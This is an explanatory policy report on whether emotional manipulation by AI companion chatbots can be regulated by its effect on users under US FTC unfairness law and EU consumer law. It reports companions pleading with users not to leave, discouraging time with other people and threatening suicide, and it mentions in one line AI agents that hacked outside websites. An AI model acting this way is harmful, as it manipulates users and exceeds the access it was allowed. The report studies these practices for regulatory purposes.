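# Regulating AI by its effect on user emotion rather than by its content

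## What it means to regulate an emotional effect

Some chatbots keep people talking by engaging their emotions, and lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and China have started to write rules for them. Many of those rules restrict what a chatbot may say, such as encouraging self-harm or talking sexually with children. Another approach judges a chatbot by its effect on the user, such as whether it keeps them from leaving or makes them dependent. Consumer law already has tests of this kind, but legislators wrote them with sales practices in mind, and it is an open question whether they would work for emotional engagement.

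Companion chatbots and general assistants both raise the issue of regulating emotional effects. A companion chatbot is a conversational AI built or sold to sustain a personal relationship with the user. *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives Replika and Character.AI as popular examples. A general assistant, such as ChatGPT, is a conversational AI sold for many tasks, though some users also treat it as a companion.

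People have grown attached to chatbots since the 1960s. Figueroa (2026), in *The Limits of Artificial Companionship*, retells the story of ELIZA, a 1966 program that answered people with open questions such as "How so?" The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, knew that no human was replying, but still asked him to leave the room while she used it. Figueroa argues that an industry organised around such attachments is new.

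### Who uses it

The Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a higher figure from a poll for Elon University, in which 65% had used a language model in the past week alone. The two surveys probably differ in wording or in whom they reached. In Britain, *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a research collection from the communications regulator Ofcom, appeared alongside a finding that eight in ten children and two thirds of adults use chatbots.

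Emotional use is less common. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026), another Elon survey, found it among 27% of American adults online, including 38% of those aged 30 to 49 and 14% of those over 65. The category is broad and includes people who only wanted amusement. Of these users, 20% had turned to AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat, or roughly 5% and 2% of adults online. The survey's methods statement, also titled *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), gives a sample of 1,000 and a margin of error of 3.68 points. Young people report more such use. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33% of whom had used AI as a companion.

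For anyone drafting a rule, which products people use matters more than how many people use them. Among the American companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI, so a rule confined to companion apps would probably leave out most of the emotional use. Dedicated apps can still have large audiences. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that one of them, run by a company called Novi, reached nearly 6.5 million people a month in late 2025.

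### One reply to a goodbye

Suppose someone tells a companion chatbot that they are logging off, and it replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) quotes this line from its audit of popular companion apps. A legislature that wants to prevent such replies can choose from three kinds of rule.

A content rule forbids a company to say or show particular things, or requires it to. A legislature might ban chatbots from claiming to have needs, or require a notice that the user is talking to software. A message that violates the ban is illegal as soon as it appears, whether or not it makes the user feel guilty. The ban is easy to enforce, because an official only has to read a transcript, but it is also easy to evade with a different message. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, "Oh, okay. But before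 you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people in the conversation more than twice as long as a plea that did claim a need, and the ban would not cover it.

A design rule forbids or requires a particular feature. It might, for example, bar any prompt to continue once a user has signalled that they are leaving. That rule would make both sentences unlawful, as well as a reminder to save an unfinished document, unless the drafter thought to exempt it. It would not cover a chatbot that starts pleading five minutes before the user signals that they are leaving.

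An effect-based standard regulates a practice according to what it does, or is likely to do, to people, regardless of the words or features it uses. A regulator would compare what users do after this reply with what they do after a plain goodbye, then decide whether the difference amounts to harm. The company could not avoid the rule by rewording the reply if the effect stayed the same. However, nobody could tell whether a message was legal just by reading it. The company would have to test or guess the message's effect, the regulator would have to prove it, and someone would have to decide which effect counts.

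Real proposals mix effect-based rules with design rules. The European Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would bar features that simulate relationships with minors in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", which is effect-based wording. The same article of the Act would also impose a design rule by restricting chatbots from reusing a minor's earlier conversations (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*).

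### Where the effect-based tests come from

Consumer law judged practices by their effects long before apps existed. In 1938, Congress gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, power over "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is now unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The European Union adopted its own general test in 2005. That test includes material distortion, which means impairing a consumer's ability to decide so that they make a decision they would not otherwise make.

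Harry Brignull, a British designer, coined the term "dark pattern" in 2010 for interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make. Regulators also call them deceptive patterns. Typical examples are an opt-out button labelled "No, I like paying full price" and an account that users can delete only from a desktop browser. Regulators applied the older consumer tests to these designs, and some legislatures added their own definitions. California's 2020 privacy law defines a dark pattern partly by its "substantial effect" on the user's autonomy.

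Most of this law developed around purchases, subscriptions and personal data, with emotion treated as a lure. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) describe how the dating company Match Group used notices like "someone likes you" to bring people back or sell them subscriptions. The FTC obtained a permanent order against the company, but the remedies concerned advertising, disclosure and cancellation. Applying the same tests to a chatbot that makes an emotional plea when it isn't selling anything at that moment would extend the law further.

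### Harmless messages that add up

A chatbot's plea for a user not to leave is an easy case for a content rule, because an official can see what is wrong with it. Much of what worries people looks innocent when each line is read separately. Roeingh imagines a companion that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells the child it missed them, promises always to be there and, when the child feels misunderstood, suggests coming back to talk. A kind aunt might do all of this, but over months the child may come to rely on the chatbot for support at the expense of other people, and a transcript of a single evening would not show it.

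Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman's companion brought up small details she had mentioned days earlier, which she took as a sign that he cared. Another woman's companion answered everything she said with a further question. When a man was leaving for school, his companion cheerfully sent him off and asked him to report back that night. One participant tried to quit the app Kindroid but could not stick to it because the animated faces seemed so alive to him. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" and say they exploit the impulse to build and look after relationships, for the product's benefit and to the user's detriment.

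The study had only sixteen volunteers, recruited largely through online forums, so it cannot show how common any of this is or that the features caused the reliance. It does show why a list of forbidden sentences would miss the problem. Remembering what someone said and asking how their day went are ordinary good manners, and a rule against them would make chatbots worse. A content rule would work for messages that were bad in themselves, such as one companion's threat of suicide when the user tried to break up with it.

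### From a passing feeling to psychiatric harm

"Emotional effect" covers outcomes of very different weight, and arguments about regulation often slide from one to another.

The mildest emotional effect is a passing feeling. In the Elon survey, about three quarters of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after talking to AI, and 16% said they felt worse. Novels also change how people feel, and a law against causing feelings would have no natural limit. A longer session is the next mildest effect. Of the same users, 27% said their bot at times wants to keep them talking. Longer sessions take time from other activities, but people also stay in conversations because they like them.

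Money is more tangible, but the amount spent does not by itself show whether anyone wronged the buyer. Figueroa cites a man whose wife discovered that he had spent $10,000 on in-app purchases for a virtual girlfriend. Yet one of Chen and Hiniker's participants, who is autistic and felt that his companion understood him, thought his $40 was well spent.

Emotional dependence is more serious than attachment. It means relying on a chatbot for emotional support in a way that the user finds hard to reduce and that harms other parts of life. Laws and researchers define it differently, and people tend to leave out the harm. In the Elon survey, 24% said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters "a lot". In China in 2023, a group of women were distressed when a "boyfriend app" suddenly closed. Both are evidence of attachment, which may or may not be harmful. Carrigan (2026), in *79% of 16-24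 year olds in UK use AI tools*, suggests that people move from practical use to conversation, then companionship, then dependence. This is plausible, but he presents it only as a conjecture.

Users may withdraw from other people because a chatbot urges them to. When one woman in the interviews travelled to see her human boyfriend, her AI companion sent messages to her phone, including "I could be better." Only 6% of the Elon respondents said their bot sometimes discourages them from talking with others. But withdrawal can also happen without any emotional design. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. The users became less lonely and saw more people in person, although 84.4% of them used AI mostly for productivity. Some had started asking other people for help again.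 Read literally, a rule against "causing social withdrawal" would cover a tool that causes withdrawal only because it is useful.

The most severe emotional effect is psychiatric harm, including delusion, self-harm and suicide. In the Elon survey, 15% said their bot at times makes them feel less in touch with reality, which falls well short of a diagnosis. Figueroa cites the deaths of a man in Belgium and a teenager in Florida after intense exchanges with chatbots. The parties to the lawsuit over the teenager's death reached a settlement in principle in January 2026, before any final ruling on the merits.

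This ordering creates a problem for anyone choosing which effect to regulate. A company can log session length to the second, but few people would call an extra half minute an injury. A psychiatric crisis is clearly an injury, but it is rare, slow to develop and usually has several possible causes. Session length is easier to measure, but a longer session is not enough to infer a crisis.

### How researchers isolate an effect

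Gallup found that young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. Its researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness drove people to AI, whether AI affected their social lives, or whether something else explained both the loneliness and the AI use.

A randomised experiment assigns people to conditions by chance. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, including in how lonely they are, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the condition, after allowing for chance differences between the groups. An A/B test is a randomised experiment that a company runs on its own users to compare two versions of a product. An app could send half its users a plain goodbye and the other half a plea to stay, then compare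 how long they stay.

Effect size, written d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, participants stayed 15.9 seconds on average after a neutral goodbye and 41.7 seconds after the "I need you" reply. The gap is about 26 seconds and the typical spread about 68, so d is 0.38. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. However, d does not measure harm, and an average can obscure large differences between people. With a spread this wide, most people must have left quickly while a few stayed for minutes, and a regulator may care mainly about those few.

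### Occurred, likely, capable, intended

Once a drafter has picked an effect, the verb still has to be settled, and it decides who must prove what.

A rule can require proof that the emotional effect occurred. The regulator or plaintiff must then find people whom the chatbot made dependent and rule out other explanations for their dependence. This version is the fairest to the company but also the slowest, because it can't be enforced until people have been harmed.

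A rule can require only that the effect was likely, as the KIDS Act proposal does. Experiments on other people then become relevant evidence, and a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. But it is hard to decide for whom the effect must be likely, and over what period. Roeingh points out that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently, and that the proposal leaves providers to predict when attachment becomes dependency.

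Capability is a much lower bar. Almost any fluent chatbot with a memory could make some lonely person dependent, so a ban based on capability would cover nearly the whole industry. Capability makes more sense as a basis for lighter duties, such as testing a product before release.

Under a rule based on intent, regulators look at the maker's memos, its targets and what it told its engineers to optimise. Such a rule can cover an attempt that failed, but it is weak against unplanned harm, which may be common with chatbots. As Roeingh notes, warm, agreeable replies can result from how developers train language models, even if nobody set out to foster dependence. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that a user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. Its message frightened the woman who received it, though the platform may never have wanted it sent.

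The same evidence can support more than one of the four, even where they differ in law. If a company runs an A/B test on its goodbye messages, finds that a plea to stay keeps people longer, and then sends that plea to everyone, its actions are evidence that the effect occurred, that it was likely to recur, and that someone wanted it.

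## Testing an emotional harm against the American unfairness standard

If the FTC wanted to sue the company that tested its goodbye messages and then sent everyone the plea, it would probably start with the unfairness test in Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Under the text in the U.S. Code (2018), the FTC has "no authority" to call a practice unfair unless it causes, or is likely to cause, a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. If the injury fails any of these three conditions, the plea is not unfair under Section 5, even if it is unpleasant to read.

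The test is narrow because the FTC once claimed broader power. In the 1970s it asserted that it could condemn practices that offended public policy or were immoral, with or without proof of injury, and it proposed restricting television advertising to children. According to Beales, who directed the agency's Bureau of Consumer Protection in the early 2000s, the *Washington Post* then called the FTC the "National Nanny", and Congress cut off its funding for several days and did not reauthorise it for fourteen years. In December 1980 the commissioners sent two senators a policy statement that put consumer injury at the centre of unfairness, and Congress wrote the core of it into law in 1994. A claim about feelings is therefore close to the kind of case that Congress wanted the agency to stop bringing.

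### Whether distress is a substantial injury

In the 1980 statement, the FTC wrote that substantial injury usually means lost money, and that unwarranted risks to health or safety can also qualify. "Emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm", by contrast, "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". The FTC's example was an advertisement that offends some viewers' tastes or social beliefs.

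The word "ordinarily" leaves room for exceptions, and a footnote describes one. In an extreme case, where someone could clearly demonstrate tangible injury, emotional effects "might possibly be considered" as a basis for unfairness. The commissioners pointed to the federal debt collection law, which bars collectors from making harassing late-night calls. The comparison is helpful for chatbots because those calls also work by emotional pressure. But Congress banned the calls in a separate statute, and the footnote is heavily hedged.

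The Senate Commerce Committee was firmer when it approved the bill that became the 1994 amendment, writing that emotional and other subjective harms "alone are not intended to make an injury unfair". The quotation comes from *Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, 2022), a submission to the FTC from a think tank that wants the agency to use its unfairness power sparingly. So users who log off feeling only guilt have not suffered a substantial injury, however many of them there are.

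Small harms of the right kind can add up, though. Another footnote in the 1980 statement allows the FTC to count "a small harm to a large number of people". The pest control company Orkin, for example, raised the annual fee on 207,000 contracts that had promised a fixed price. Each customer lost about seven dollars a year, according to Beales, and the company took in more than $7.5 million.

A lawyer might apply the same arithmetic to goodbyes. De Freitas and colleagues measured about 26 extra seconds for the "I need you" reply, so a million such goodbyes would take up roughly 7,200 hours. Everyone agrees that paying seven dollars you don't owe is a loss, but some of the people who stayed were presumably enjoying themselves, so the FTC would first have to show that a typical user minded the extra time.

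Lost time can count as an injury when a company causes it by obstruction. John Zuccarini registered some 6,000 misspelt versions of popular web addresses, and when people who landed on them closed one advertising window, several more opened. Some visitors had to spend up to twenty minutes closing windows, or switch off the computer and lose their work. The FTC alleged that this was unfair, and Beales describes the injury as the obstruction itself, multiplied by many thousands of visitors. The case was much easier than one about an AI companion whose users mostly like it, because Zuccarini's visitors wanted nothing he was showing them.

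A more promising approach is to treat emotion as the cause of an injury that the law already recognises. If a chatbot's design leads people to spend money they didn't mean to spend, stop sleeping or need psychiatric treatment, the injury is financial or medical and the "emotional impact" sentence is no longer an obstacle. But the FTC then has to connect the design to those outcomes, which is much harder than measuring how long users stay after saying goodbye.

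### Cases in which the FTC counted distress

The most useful precedent concerns the video game Fortnite. In December 2022 the Department of Justice sued its maker, Epic Games, on the FTC's behalf. Part of the *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2022) concerned default settings that matched children and teenagers with strangers, showed their account names and left voice and text chat switched on.

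The complaint listed bullying, threats, sexual harassment and exposure to "psychologically traumatizing issues" such as suicide. One Epic employee found 834 support cases from the past year containing the words "kill myself". A parent wrote that a friend from the game had told their nine-year-old son he was going to kill himself that night, and that it "shook him to the core". The government presented this as evidence of substantial injury.

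This comes close to an effect-based standard. The FTC objected to a setting because of its predictable effects, and did not need to say which words players could use. But the distress came from other players, some of them criminals, and was accompanied by physical danger. Wilson (2022), a Republican commissioner who had often objected to FTC overreach, supported the unfairness claim because she had reason to believe that Epic knew of a substantial risk and "did not take simple steps" to address it. Her *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson* describes three criminal cases, including one in which a man flew to another state to meet a 13-year-old boy he had found through the game. It therefore gives little support to a case about distress alone.

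The FTC's *Epic Games, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2023) describes a separate case that Epic settled about unwanted purchases. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Two Epic Cases from the FTC*, earlier FTC cases about in-app purchases had focused on children, while this one covered users of all ages. The case helps anyone arguing that an interface can be unfair to adults, but it doesn't help with emotional harm, because the injury was an unauthorised charge.

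Distress is more central to the FTC's privacy cases. Wilson cites earlier actions over revenge pornography, a stalking app and home cameras that strangers could look through. Szóka adds the settlements over rented computers with a secret "detective mode", which logged keystrokes and took photographs through the webcam. Much of the harm to the victims must have been fear and humiliation, but the FTC tended to plead a more tangible harm as well. In the home camera case, it alleged that the security flaw made people more likely to be targeted by criminals and stalkers.

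Older law also supports privacy cases. Szóka suggests that the FTC could compare secret surveillance to the tort of intrusion upon seclusion, in which the wrong is the highly offensive intrusion itself. The nearest tort for emotional pressure is intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires outrageous conduct, and a sad message at bedtime would rarely meet that standard.

Nearly all of these cases ended in settlements, so no judge decided whether the FTC was right to count the distress. When the agency litigated a camera case against the manufacturer D-Link in 2017, the judge dismissed its unfairness claims. The FTC had described security flaws but had not identified anyone who lost money or whose private data was exposed, and the judge called this "a mere possibility of injury at best". A complaint about a companion app would probably need to identify users who were actually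 injured, even though the statute also covers likely injury.

### Whether the user could have closed the app

The company's obvious defence is that anybody can close an app. Beales argues that the FTC should respect consumers' choices when they could have chosen differently. Fast food and fast cars may do more harm than good, he writes, but banning them is up to Congress. He thinks unwise choices justify educating consumers but not suing sellers.

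The FTC gave a working definition of avoidability in 1984, in a case about International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel. According to Szóka, consumers can avoid an injury when they have reason to expect it and a way to escape it. They may also be able to limit the damage afterwards if they know how. A user therefore needs both knowledge and a way to act on it, and a chatbot can interfere with either.

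A user may not expect a companion's first plea to stay, but by the tenth they know what happens at goodbye and can leave without reading it. Dependence is harder to foresee. Someone who installs a companion for amusement has little reason to expect that in four months they won't be able to give it up, while the company may have usage data that shows how often this happens. The tractor owners similarly had no way to learn about the fuel hazard unless the company told them. Slow dependence is therefore easier to describe as unavoidable than a plea's effect on session length, though it is harder to prove.

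A company could try to remove the surprise with a warning. In *Davis v. HSBC* (2012), a federal appeals court rejected a customer's complaint about a credit card's annual fee because the advertisement mentioned other restrictions and the applicant had to tick a box accepting the terms. A notice that a companion "may be habit-forming" might work the same way against an adult's claim. It should work less well against a claim by someone who was already attached when the notice appeared, because they would know about the risk but might no longer be able to avoid it.

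Attachment makes it harder, but not impossible, for users to leave, and the unfairness standard may cover that. The FTC said in 1980 that it acts against sellers who unreasonably create "or take advantage of" an obstacle to free choice. Under that wording, a company could be liable for exploiting its users' loneliness even if it didn't cause it. The commissioners cited Arthur Murray, a dance studio whose salesmen worked in teams, used emotional pressure and refused to let customers leave the room until they had signed a contract. They also cited sellers of fake cancer cures, who exploited people too ill to resist.

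Both examples are much more extreme than a line of text on a phone, and the FTC wrote that it would apply the idea of undue influence only to "substantial coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury. Still, Zuccarini's visitors could always switch off the computer, and the FTC did not accept that as a reasonable way to escape because they would lose their work. An attached user who deletes a companion also loses something. The user in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who kept returning to Kindroid could have deleted the app at any time, and a court would have to decide whether it was reasonable to expect him to.

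Users might also avoid the harm by switching to a competitor. When the FTC restricted certain harsh loan terms, an appeals court agreed in 1985 that borrowers couldn't avoid them, partly because they had no practical way to shop for better ones. Someone using a companion app could look for another that handles goodbyes more politely. But people attached to a particular character may not be able to take it with them, so being able to switch helps most before they become attached.

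The user's age changes the answer more than anything else. The FTC treated advertisements urging children to call premium phone lines as unfair because parents could not avoid the charges. In the Fortnite case, Epic provided a switch for voice chat but placed it deep in a settings page. According to the Department of Justice, one of Epic's programmers found his ten-year-old nephew muting the television because the family hadn't found the switch. The maker of a companion app for teenagers could expect the same argument about any control that neither the teenagers nor their parents are likely to find.

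### What the benefits have to outweigh, and who proves it

Most practices do some good and some harm, so the FTC has to judge their net effect. It also counts the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork, limits on the flow of information and weaker incentives to innovate. Beales gives the example of credit card fraud. Shops could prevent a lot of it by demanding photo identification for every purchase, but the inconvenience would probably harm customers more than the fraud does.

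Much depends on what the FTC compares the practice with. The FTC would be challenging only the plea, so the fair comparison is with the same companion saying an ordinary goodbye. The company will want to count the benefits of the whole product, including the comfort that most companion users reported in the Elon survey.

Courts and regulators have reasoned this way before. When the FTC sued Amazon over children's in-app purchases, the company argued that customers liked a seamless experience. The judge ruled in 2016 that this was "not incompatible" with asking the account holder to approve a charge. In the Fortnite case, the Department of Justice quoted Epic's lead researcher on user experience, who had told executives that Riot, another games company, had as much chat and less abuse after making text chat opt-in. Similarly, an AI companion that responded to a user leaving with a plain goodbye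 would probably keep nearly everything people value in it.

The harms of a companion's memory and warmth are hard to separate from the benefits. If a companion forgot everything overnight, people might become less dependent on it, but they would also lose much of what they came for. The FTC would have to show that the harm to some users outweighs the benefit to all the others, and there is no agreed way to compare the two. Beales thinks the agency should not intervene when harms and benefits are closely balanced, as they may well be for these features.

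A practice can be unfair even if it rarely causes injury, when preventing the injury would cost little. International Harvester had sold 1.3 million tractors, and Szóka puts the number of injuries from the fuel defect at twelve. The FTC still found the company's failure to warn unfair, because a warning would have cost almost nothing. By the same reasoning, the FTC could condemn a plea that pushes only a few users into a crisis, if it could show that the plea did so and that the company could easily have stopped sending it.

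The FTC bears the burden of proof, which includes showing that the benefits do not outweigh the injury. Congress placed the test under the heading "Standard of proof" and worded it as a limit on the agency's authority. But a company can't answer the FTC's evidence with assertion alone. When Amazon argued that the FTC's demands would stifle innovation, the judge found the claim too vague and unsupported to require a trial. A company that makes AI companions and claims that their pleas comfort people should expect to need evidence.

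### When a false claim would be enough

Section 5 also prohibits deception, which means misleading reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. Beales calls deception a shortcut because the FTC can assume that a false claim has no benefits worth keeping, and so skip weighing them.

It is hard to show that anyone believed a chatbot's "I need you!", even though the line looks like an obvious case of deception because software needs nobody. Users may know that the line is fiction and still be moved by it, much as Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary was by ELIZA. The most effective message in the comparison by De Freitas and colleagues only offered to say one more thing, and it would be odd to build a case on whether the chatbot really wanted to. Beales warned the FTC against straining to find implied claims that nobody made, because doing so can suppress truthful information.

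A deception claim works better against what the company itself says about its product. If it advertises a companion as a licensed therapist, or as proven to cure loneliness when it has no such proof, the FTC can proceed without measuring anyone's attachment. A false assurance can also support an unfairness case. When hackers stole customers' card details from Wyndham, a hotel company, an appeals court found it plausible that the customers could not have avoided the harm, in part because Wyndham had told them its security was reasonable. A company that promotes its companion as safe for vulnerable people will struggle to argue that those people should have seen the danger.

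### State law and California's "substantial effect"

States have their own consumer protection statutes, and many let injured customers sue, which the FTC Act does not. Some state courts, including those of Illinois and Connecticut, still use older criteria that the FTC gave up, such as whether a practice is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". "Oppressive" describes emotional pressure much better than "substantial injury" does, but it leaves companies less sure of what they may do. State officials have begun to test such theories on chatbots. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the Florida attorney general's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, to become a model for other plaintiffs, whether or not it succeeds.

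The wording of California's privacy law comes closest to an effect-based standard. It treats an interface as a dark pattern if the design has the "substantial effect" of undermining people's autonomy or interfering with their decisions. Under the state's regulations, the designer's intent is relevant but not decisive. Nobody has to prove an injury, show that users couldn't avoid it, or weigh it against benefits.

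However, the definition has a narrow use. It helps decide whether someone has validly consented to the use of their personal data, because the law does not count agreement obtained through a dark pattern as consent. The definition would fit well if a companion told users it would be hurt if they stopped sharing their data. But a companion that pleads with users to keep talking isn't asking for consent to anything. It is also debatable whether a sentence that a model generates during a chat is part of the "user interface".

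The definition also leaves open how large an effect must be to count as "substantial". California's regulators partly avoided this problem by adding design rules, such as a rule that the more private option may not take more steps than the less private one. An official can check that by counting clicks. Officials have no equivalent count for a message that makes someone feel guilty, so a legislature that used the same phrase in a chatbot law would have to specify how much impairment is too much.

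### The argument for keeping feelings out

Szóka argues that lawmaking is essentially deciding which injuries deserve government action and which to leave to consumers. The FTC can find out how much money customers have lost, but it has to decide whether their sadness is a matter for the law, and Szóka thinks elected representatives should make that kind of choice. He also warns that the Supreme Court has become less willing to let agencies settle large policy questions without clear instructions from Congress, and that an adventurous FTC could lose more of its unfairness power than it gains. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) revives the agency's old nickname to criticise its approach to AI, which it compares to the children's advertising episode.

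This argument is partly persuasive, because people react very differently to the same AI companion and a company can't know in advance whom a message will hurt. If distress alone were enough to make a practice unfair, the FTC could act against a sad film or a charity appeal.

However, Szóka's position does not rule out a chatbot case. He objects mainly to industry-wide rules about subjective harm and recommends that the FTC pursue such theories through individual cases. The argument also depends on a clearer division between subjective and objective harm than exists. Emotional dependence, as defined here, includes damage to other parts of a person's life, and an outsider can check whether someone has failed their exams or tried repeatedly to delete an app. Citing an objective harm did not protect the FTC in the 1970s either. Szóka concedes that the children's advertising proposal involved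 health risks, and Congress punished the agency anyway, which suggests that the breadth of the proposal mattered at least as much as the type of injury.

The objection therefore defeats a case built on guilt or sadness alone, but not one in which emotional pressure leads to an injury that others can verify. The FTC's best case would probably involve minors, documented harm to their health or finances, and a company that knew from its own tests how its pleas affected users and could have used a harmless goodbye instead. A case about a lonely adult who talked for longer than planned and regretted it the next morning is very unlikely to succeed.

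### The guidance on attachment, and what happened to it

In 2023, FTC staff warned companies on the agency's business blog that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it causes people to take actions "contrary to their intended goals". That could describe someone who meant to go to bed but stayed up to comfort a chatbot, although the staff were mainly worried about harmful decisions in areas such as money, health and jobs.

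Atleson's 2024 guidance, *Succor Borne Every Minute*, was more specific. He told companies not to manipulate people through the attachments they form with chatbots, for example by getting them to pay for more services. He also wrote that a bot should not beg to stay switched on when users try to cancel a subscription, and compared such begging to that of Hal 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. This is the nearest federal officials have come to describing the plea in the De Freitas audit. But Atleson was writing about "commercial manipulation", and his examples involve a sale or a cancellation, as did the FTC's case over Amazon Prime. He did not say whether a chatbot may beg someone to stay in a free conversation.

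The guidance is no longer current FTC advice. The agency removed every business blog post from the Biden years, leaving none dated between 21 December 2020 and 7 March 2025, according to Engadget's *The FTC has removed all business blog posts from the Biden administration*. Common Dreams later reported that the agency had taken down more posts about AI. Atleson's text is still available on a New York University website.

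The removed staff blog post was never binding, and the FTC could not have fined a company for ignoring it. Section 5 has not changed since 2024, and a later commission could bring the case that Atleson described without republishing his advice. But a company accused of exploiting attachment can now point out that the agency withdrew its only warning on the subject.

The FTC's recent public work on AI has mostly concerned issues other than emotional harm. In July 2026 it asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, which PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) describes as aimed at political bias. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers, but declined to say more. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reported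 this alongside the companies' disclosures that their AI agents had hacked outside websites. Emotional attachment does come up in the inquiry into companion chatbots that the FTC opened in September 2025.

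## Testing emotional pressure against European consumer and AI law

A European regulator could act against the company whose AI companion pleads with users without proving that anyone was injured. Under the general test in the EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the wrong is impairing a consumer's decision, even if the consumer ends up no worse off. The regulator also need not show that users couldn't avoid the practice, or weigh it against the product's benefits. This makes the test much better suited to emotional pressure than the American unfairness test. But the directive protects only certain decisions, and it is doubtful that staying in a conversation is one of them.

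### How the directive tests a practice

The directive's general clause has two conditions. The practice must fall short of professional diligence, which is roughly the care consumers can expect from an honest company in that trade. It must also materially distort consumers' economic behaviour, or be likely to. This second condition is the effect-based one. As the directive defines it, the practice must "appreciably impair" the consumer's ability to make an informed decision, and that impairment must lead them to take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken.

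Transactional decisions include whether and on what terms to buy a product, whether to keep it, and whether to exercise a right under the contract. Deciding to do nothing also counts, so an AI companion that talks a subscriber out of cancelling has caused a transactional decision.

The regulator normally judges the effect on an average consumer, whom EU courts describe as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The directive's preamble says this "is not a statistical test", so judges can decide for themselves how people typically react. A regulator therefore does not need to run an experiment, but a court can also disregard one. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, the EU's Court of Justice added that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. That ruling will make it harder for a company to argue that any reasonable adult would ignore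 a sad message from a chatbot.

A stricter standard protects people who are especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". If a company could reasonably foresee that a practice would distort only that group's behaviour, the court judges the practice by its effect on an average member of the group. Teenagers clearly qualify because of their age, but lonely adults mostly don't, because loneliness is neither an infirmity nor a form of credulity. This is so even though the maker of an AI companion may know better than anyone which of its users are lonely.

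### Whether staying in a chat is a transactional decision

The directive plainly applies if a companion begs a user to renew a subscription. It is less clear whether the directive applies when the companion only begs the user to stay and sells nothing, as in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

The Court of Justice has read "transactional decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), a supermarket had advertised a cheap laptop that a customer couldn't find in the shop. The court held that deciding to enter a shop counts, because it is directly related to deciding whether to buy. A regulator could argue by analogy that deciding to keep chatting counts too, because a longer chat leads to a subscription or to more advertising. The company would answer that its user, unlike the shopper, wasn't considering a purchase when saying goodnight.

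In 2021 the European Commission sided with the regulator. Its guidance on the directive treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. However, guidance does not bind courts, and the Commission's 2024 review of consumer law found existing rules neither clear nor effective enough against designs that induce digital addiction, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields. The explanatory memorandum to the Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) attributes this to the directive's origins in a market that "pre-dated the data and attention economy".

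A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) proposes to fix this by extending the directive's definition of "commercial practices" to every influence, design and interaction that people encounter online. It would also make exploiting someone's digital vulnerability a breach of professional diligence. If an AI companion became more affectionate whenever a user seemed low, the regulator could then object to the exploitation without waiting for a sale.

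### Emotional pressure as undue influence

The directive separately prohibits aggressive practices, which include harassment, coercion and undue influence. A company exerts undue influence if it exploits a position of power to pressure a consumer and significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The ban on aggressive practices also protects "freedom of choice or conduct". That wording fits an emotional plea better than the general clause, because someone who gives in to guilt may be well informed.

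European law already treats one use of guilt in selling as unfair. The annex to the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances, including explicitly telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk if they don't buy. An AI companion that told users it would be shut down unless they subscribed would come close to this, although a court would have to decide whether "job or livelihood" can apply to a fictional character.

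The Court of Justice came near the same point in a 2019 case about the phone company Orange Polska, whose customers had to sign contracts while a courier waited. The court held that the courier's presence was not enough to make the practice aggressive, and that undue influence requires pressure that forces the consumer's will. But it gave examples of conduct that could make it aggressive, including a courier telling the customer that his employer may rate him badly if the customer doesn't sign. That customer risks nothing by refusing and would feel only sympathy or embarrassment, so the ruling supports treating an emotional appeal as pressure.

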